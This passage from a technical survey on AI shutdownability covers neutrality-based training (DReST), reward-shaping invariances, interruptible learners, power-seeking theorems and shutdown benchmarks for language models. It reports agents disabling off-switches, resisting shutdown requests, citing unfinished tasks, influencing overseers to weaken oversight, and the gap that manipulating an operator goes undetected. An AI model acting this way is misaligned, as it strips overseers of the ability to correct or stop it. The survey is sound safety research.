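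A neutral agent can also have a reason to commit in advance to resisting shutdown if it gets good news. In one of Thornley's examples, it can build a robot that will resist on its behalf whenever the next step looks profitable. A larger share of long runs are then profitable, which raises their average value from 2.5 to 3.33. An agent that weights the two possible lengths equally would give up about 0.4 in every run to build the robot. Thornley expects such commitments to be rare because the agent has to give something up to make them and must be able to bind itself. An agent that cannot bind itself has no reason to resist once the news arrives.

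Another exception is resistance that requires no sacrifice from the agent. Thornley imagines an agent that builds a paperclip factory on top of its shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. The agent isn't trying to avoid shutdown, and several widely separated buttons would probably solve the problem. Like Hudson's transformation, though, Thornley's method doesn't discourage actions that prevent shutdown as a by-product of doing the task well.

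Hudson argues that Thornley's approach can reduce performance and doesn't ensure corrigibility, because the agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. In the investment example, an agent with the same utilities would invest even if its chance of still running at the next step were one in a million, and the user would almost certainly lose $1. After a shutdown command, it might likewise sacrifice useful work to prepare for the unlikely case in which it keeps running. The designer could scale the utilities to give less weight to that case, but the weights would not adjust when a command arrived. The criticism is sound on performance but less damaging on corrigibility, since preparing to survive is different from giving something up to make survival more likely, and a neutral agent has no reason to do the latter for its own sake.

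### Training agents to be neutral

Ordinary rewards can't train this behaviour reliably, because a Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that makes no random choices. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, therefore use a reward that depends on the agent's earlier choices, which it can't remember. They call it DReST, for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". The agent plays the same small game many times, and each time it can press a button that delays shutdown. In round i, its reward for collecting a coin of value c is

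λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could have collected in a run of this length.

Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent collects everything available each time. It earns 1 in the first round. In the second it earns 0.95 if it repeats the same length and 1.05 if it switches. Alternating would earn the most, but the agent can't remember what it chose, so the best it can do is choose each length half the time. Because the reward is divided by m, a long run with more coins earns no more than a short run with fewer. Thornley, Roman and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for this reward spreads its choices evenly over the lengths and collects as much as possible at each.

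Their first agents learned to do this in a single gridworld. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether the behaviour carries over to new situations. They used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train agents on 976 gridworlds, then tested them on 200 others. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the game. Usefulness is the share of available coins an agent collects, given the length it has chosen. Neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses two lengths equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

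| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

With the ordinary reward, every agent had a neutrality of 0. Cullen and colleagues suggest that DReST made the gridworld agents more useful on new grids because choosing at random kept them from overfitting to the training grids.

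Usefulness does not count what an agent loses by choosing a shorter run. In 1,000 test scenarios, the language model trained with the ordinary reward always delayed shutdown to get the larger coin, while the DReST model did so 436 times and took the smaller coin 564 times. If the coins were worth 4 and 2, as in one example prompt, the DReST model would collect 2.87 on average instead of 4. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that total coins would be closer to what people usually mean by usefulness, but an agent that maximised them would prefer longer runs.

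They also gave the language models 100 scenarios in which they could gain more reward by influencing a human overseer in a way that weakened oversight. The model trained with the ordinary reward did this 91% of the time, and the DReST model 47%. This is a large reduction, but Thornley's theory predicts that a competent neutral agent would never give anything up to resist shutdown. We would expect a rate close to half from a model that treats the two options as runs of different lengths and picks one at random. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested whether their agents follow Neutrality+ when the length of a run is uncertain, the situation the theory relies on. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a project that also involves Thornley, is a more realistic test. It inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an agent at work, and lets the agent check that the request is genuine before deciding whether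 to stop.

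## Agents that are trained rather than perfectly optimal

Agents that learn by trial and error rarely arrive at an exactly optimal policy, but a version of the argument about reward changes still applies to them. If training on two reward functions produces the same policy, the agent seeks power under both or under neither. However, depending on the training method, a reward change that leaves the optimal policies unchanged can still alter the policy that training produces.

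### Noisy choices

A common model of an imperfect agent lets it make mistakes but makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. In this model, called Boltzmann rationality, the agent chooses action a in state s with a probability proportional to

exp(−β × gap(s, a))

The inverse temperature β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows the agent's behavior approaches that of an optimal agent.

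Skalse and colleagues prove that in a fixed environment, the only reward changes that preserve this policy are potential-based shaping, S′-redistribution and combinations of the two. Shaping and redistribution preserve it because they leave every action gap unchanged. Adding a constant at every step does too, since this is shaping with the same potential everywhere. Multiplying the rewards multiplies the gaps, so it changes how often the agent makes each mistake.

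With β at 5, the off-switch machine disables its switch with probability 1/(1 + exp(−5 × 0.71)), or 97%, each time it chooses in W. If the owner divides every reward by ten, the gap falls from 0.71 to 0.071 and the probability falls to 59%.

This is less of an improvement than it seems, because the machine faces the same choice again at every step it stays in W. If it disables the switch with probability p at each step, its chance of doing so before somebody shuts it down is

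p / (1 − 0.9(1 − p))

which is 93% when p is 59%. Even a machine that chooses completely at random has a 91% chance.

Shrinking the rewards also makes the machine work less. Suppose it can also idle in P for no reward. Each idle step loses 1 under the original rewards, so the machine works 99.3% of the time in P. With rewards a tenth of the size, it works 62% of the time, and its return from P, measured in the original rewards, falls from 9.93 to 6.22. The owner has given up more than a third of the work in P to lower the chance of a disabled switch from 99.7% to 93%.

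A more selective change does less damage. The owner can shrink only one action gap without changing the optimal policy, for example by raising the reward for working in W from 1 to 1.7. This reduces the gap in W to 0.01 and p to 51%, while the machine still works 99.3% of the time in P. But it has a 91% chance of eventually disabling its switch. To bring that chance below 10%, the owner would have to make working in W worth about 0.9 more than disabling the switch, which would change the optimal policy.

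### Bonuses for randomness

Some algorithms encourage random choices on purpose, by adding a bonus for the entropy, or unpredictability, of the agent's actions. The action values then satisfy

Q(s, a) = the expected value of R(s, a, s′) + (γ/β) × log Σ exp(βQ(s′, a′))

where the sum runs over the next actions a′. This is the Bellman equation with a smoothed version of the maximum. Subtracting Φ(s′) from each Q(s′, a′) lowers the smoothed maximum by Φ(s′), just as it would lower the ordinary one, so the earlier proof for shaping carries over. Skalse and colleagues show that the resulting policy has exactly the same invariances as the Boltzmann-rational one.

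Scaling has a larger effect here. Under the original rewards, the machine again disables its switch 97% of the time. After the owner divides the rewards by ten, it disables the switch 41% of the time. The entropy bonus now matters more, and the machine can earn it only in W, where it has a choice. This result depends on how many actions the modeller gives each state. If the machine can also idle in P, it can earn the bonus there, and the figure rises to 71%.

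### Language models and reference models

Developers often train language models to maximise reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the same model before that stage of training. The usual penalty is a number τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a single choice, the best policy gives action a a probability proportional to

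(probability under the reference model) × exp(value of a / τ)

Adding a constant to every value changes nothing. Dividing every value by ten has the same effect as multiplying the penalty by ten.

Suppose a model faces a one-off choice between disabling a switch, for a reward of 9, and working, for a reward of 8.29. Let τ be 0.2, and let the reference model disable the switch 1% of the time. The trained model then disables it 26% of the time. Dividing both rewards by ten lowers this to 1.4%, but only because it keeps the model close to a reference that seldom disables the switch. The model would also stay closer to the reference in everything else, so it would learn less of the task. If the reference model usually disabled the switch, the trained model would still usually disable it after the same rescaling.

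Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), another method for training language models, discards the scale of the rewards altogether. It samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each one by

(its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Multiplying every reward by c and adding b multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by c, and the b cancels. So dividing the rewards by ten has no effect, as long as the algorithm separately applies any penalty for leaving the reference model. Two responses with rewards of 1 and 1.001 get the same pair of scores as two with rewards of 1 and 2, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that programmers often add to avoid dividing by zero. An owner who made the advantage of disabling the switch very small would gain nothing if that advantage was the only difference between the responses. A version that subtracts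 the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation cancels only b.

Shaping also cancels when the algorithm scores whole episodes by their discounted return. All the responses start from the same prompt, so if the final state has a potential of zero, shaping subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from each return.

### What a finite run learns

Shaping can change what an agent learns in a limited time, even though it can't change the optimal policy. Its effect, as Wiewiora proved, is the same as that of different starting estimates. The proof concerns Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate of each action's value. After taking an action, it moves that action's estimate part of the way towards

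reward + γ × (the highest estimate in the next state)

Suppose one learner receives the shaped rewards and a second receives the original rewards, but the second learner's initial estimates for every action in each state s are higher by Φ(s). When both take the same step from s to s′, shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first learner's error. The second learner's error changes by the same amount, because its target is higher by γΦ(s′) and the estimate it is correcting is higher by Φ(s). Both learners therefore make the same corrections, and their estimates always differ by Φ(s). Most common rules for choosing actions use only the differences between estimates in the same state, so under those rules the two learners also behave identically.

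The off-switch machine's starting estimates can determine whether it ever discovers that disabling its switch is better. Suppose all its estimates start at zero, it always takes the action with the highest estimate, and somebody restarts it in W after each shutdown. If it happens to work first, its estimate for working rises above zero and stays there, so it never tries disabling the switch. If the owner then adds shaping with a potential of 20 in W and 0 elsewhere, a step of work earns −1 if the machine stays on and −19 if somebody shuts it down. The estimate for working drops below zero, and the machine tries disabling the switch.

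An owner could also use shaping to delay that discovery. But a machine that keeps exploring will eventually try the switch, and one that doesn't explore will also miss useful strategies. Wiewiora notes that when initial estimates are below the true values, the time needed to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Optimistic estimates avoid this in deterministic environments.

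*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for exact equivalence unrealistically strict. It also cites a proof that some forms of shaping speed up learners that use a model of the environment.

Recent experiments show how large these effects can be. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to cross a grid, using a potential that rose towards the goal. They tried starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1, and added various constants to the potential. When only reaching the goal earned a reward, the agents learned the best route within 250,000 steps only if the constant matched the starting estimates. When each step instead gave a reward of −1, some runs failed even with the matching constant. That constant made every ending attractive, including running out of time,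 and the agents in the failed runs stayed near a place where an earlier episode had timed out.

*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* tests a potential based on the agent's current value estimates. Because this potential changes during training, Wiewiora's equivalence doesn't cover it. Scores rose by more than 10% in 21 of 40 Atari games and fell in 6, but these counts use the best shaping strength for each game. The median score across all the games rose from 45% to 60% of human level.

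Shaping can also make learning harder. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent rarely scores by chance, so designers often add a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three earlier methods of adding such a bonus without changing the optimal policies. All three ended with lower scores than the ordinary bonus, though for one of them the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Another, tested in single runs, never scored. It subtracts the whole bonus at the end of the episode, when discounting makes the necessary penalty very large. With a discount factor of 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step of a 1,000-step episode requires a penalty of about 23,000 on the last. The paper's own method adjusts the bonus only where it would change which action is better,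 and its best version outscored the ordinary bonus.

None of these experiments measured power-seeking, but their results suggest that a potential could speed up or delay the discovery of a power-seeking strategy, depending on where it leads the agent early in training.

### Learners that ignore interruptions

Some learning algorithms ignore the effect of interruptions without any change to the reward function. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. The robot may learn to stay inside, because the interruptions make outdoor work less rewarding.

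Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own policy, as if the robot had chosen to stop. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, does not have it, but they show that a simple modification fixes this.

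A variant of the off-switch example shows why. Suppose an operator interrupts the machine on 20% of its steps in W, making it idle for one step each time, and nobody can interrupt it in P. Q-learning updates its estimates using the best next action, even if an interruption prevents the machine from taking it. It therefore learns that working in W is worth 10 and disabling the switch is worth 9, so the machine does not disable the switch. Sarsa uses the action the machine actually takes next, so its estimates include the work lost to interruptions. Even if the machine worked on every uninterrupted step, Sarsa's estimate for working would be only 8.2, so the machine learns to disable the switch.

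The two learners have the same reward function and environment, but they behave differently because Q-learning calculates its values as if interruptions didn't happen. Compensation similarly makes an agent plan as if nobody will press its button. The Q-learning result relies on the agent being able to return to every state and continuing to explore. Orseau and Armstrong therefore require that the agent obey interruptions with a probability that starts below 1 and rises towards 1 slowly enough for the agent to keep learning. Their result doesn't cover permanent shutdown, because the agent never returns from it.

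### Whether trained networks pursue reward

Turner, who led the work on POWER, later criticised this way of reasoning about trained agents. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that getting a lot of reward doesn't make an agent a reward optimiser. A reward optimiser would reliably choose reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. One trained to eat pizza, for example, would skip the pizza if it could get the reward anyway. A later note limits the essay's argument to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. These methods adjust a network's parameters directly to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

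In 2023, Turner added a warning to an earlier post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, which explains the theorems about optimal policies. The warning describes the post as correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. Others disagree about how widely this criticism applies. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Gwern's claim is plausible for a program that predicts the reward from each possible plan and carries out the best one.

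If Turner is right, we can't predict that a trained network will seek power just because its reward function's optimal policies do. We also can't assume that a network will leave its off switch alone because the optimal policies would, since it can learn a goal that matches the reward only in training, as the CoinRun agent did.

The invariance results remain relevant to policy-gradient training even if the network doesn't pursue reward. Policy-gradient methods change the parameters in the direction that raises the policy's expected return J fastest. Shaping and positive rescaling turn J into cJ − k, which has the same direction of fastest increase. With exact calculations, they would only multiply the size of each update by c, which the owner could cancel by adjusting the learning rate. Real training estimates the direction from samples, so shaping can still affect how noisy the updates are.

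### Satisficers and other decision rules

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that power-seeking tendencies don't require optimal behaviour, so an agent that doesn't try to maximise anything may still seek power. The paper considers any decision rule with adjustable settings, such as the utility it assigns to each outcome. Suppose A and B are two sets of outcomes. The rule is retargetable from A to B if, whenever its settings make A more likely than B, rearranging them can make B more likely than A.

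If n such rearrangements are always available and never produce the same arrangement twice, then by the theorem at least n times as many arrangements favour B as favour A. The proof pairs each arrangement that favours A with n arrangements of its own that favour B.

For example, suppose the video-game character Pac-Man can be caught by a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. An optimal agent chooses the ghost in two of the six possible arrangements and a fruit in the other four. A satisficer picks at random among outcomes that are good enough. If it accepts any utility of at least 5, it is equally likely to end up with the ghost or a fruit in four of the arrangements, and certain to get a fruit in the other two. No arrangement makes the ghost more likely than a fruit. A rule that always chooses the ghost, whatever the utilities,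 isn't retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more powerful training methods will be more retargetable, because a useful method can train agents for many different goals. Thorstad's objection to counting still applies, because the theorem counts possible settings and a designer won't choose among them at random.

A satisficer also responds differently from an optimal agent when the owner transforms its rewards. Suppose the off-switch machine picks at random among those of its two deterministic policies that have an expected return of at least 5. Never disabling the switch returns 5.26 and disabling it returns 9, so the machine disables the switch half the time. Shaping with a potential of 1 in W lowers these returns to 4.26 and 8. Only disabling now meets the threshold, so the machine always does it. Multiplying the original rewards by 0.6 has the same result, because the returns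 become 3.16 and 5.4.

Neither shaping nor positive rescaling can produce the opposite result. Both preserve the ranking of policies, so disabling the switch always has the higher return. It therefore meets any minimum return that the other policy meets.

### Shutdown requests to language models

Tests on language models measure what trained systems do, whether or not those systems pursue reward. In *ShutdownMod*, an agent receives a shutdown request partway through a recorded software task. It can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check the request's digital signature.

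Its developers tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections, using six wordings of the request and ten interruption points, for a total of 63,000 trials. The agents failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (recorded sessions with real developers).

The developers also ran tests without the signature check. In some of these, they planted the shutdown request in a file or query result that the agent read during its task, so that the right response was to keep working. The results for Terminal-Bench 2 were:

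| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

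Six of the seven models complied more often when they could check the signature. The two sets of trials also used different numbers of interruption points, but that is unlikely to explain differences as large as Qwen's or Kimi's. Without the check, the models that stopped most reliably for genuine requests also tended to stop for planted ones. An agent that stops for a planted request fails at the task, so a low rate of resistance doesn't by itself make an agent useful.

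Some of the agents' stated reasons resemble the off-switch machine's incentive. In 12% to 26% of the failures, depending on the collection, the agent said that the task came first. After a warning that it had nearly used up its token budget and must stop, Kimi wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In all three collections, agents complied most often when told that the task had been cancelled. We would expect this if they were continuing to finish the task, because cancellation removes that reason. But on Terminal-Bench 2, the most common stated reason was that the request to stop looked suspicious, and on SWE-bench agents gave no reason in about half the failures. A stated reason may also differ from the actual cause of the behaviour.

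*ShutdownMod* can't detect the off-switch machine's strategy of preventing shutdown before anyone asks for it, because every trial includes a shutdown request and the agent has no earlier opportunity to interfere. The developers note that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would count as fully compliant.

The tests also can't show whether greater compliance worsens performance on the task. In the two benchmark collections, the developers blocked the agent's commands after the request and didn't measure how well it would have completed the work. In earlier experiments, clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance in the tests by Schlatter and colleagues, and Hudson's prompt nearly stopped models from disabling a monitor. Both results are compatible with the argument about reward changes, because an instruction to accept shutdown changes what the model is supposed to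 do. However, they don't show how much less useful work the model would do under the new instructions.

Measuring that requires trials in which nobody asks the agent to stop. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) includes such trials as a control. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini check the health of a server using commands they choose, and in most trials a halt arrives after the first or second command, either as a message or in a command's output. The control trials, which have no halt, confirm that the agent would otherwise finish. An experimenter could run the same control before and after changing the agent's instructions or training and compare the quality of the finished work.
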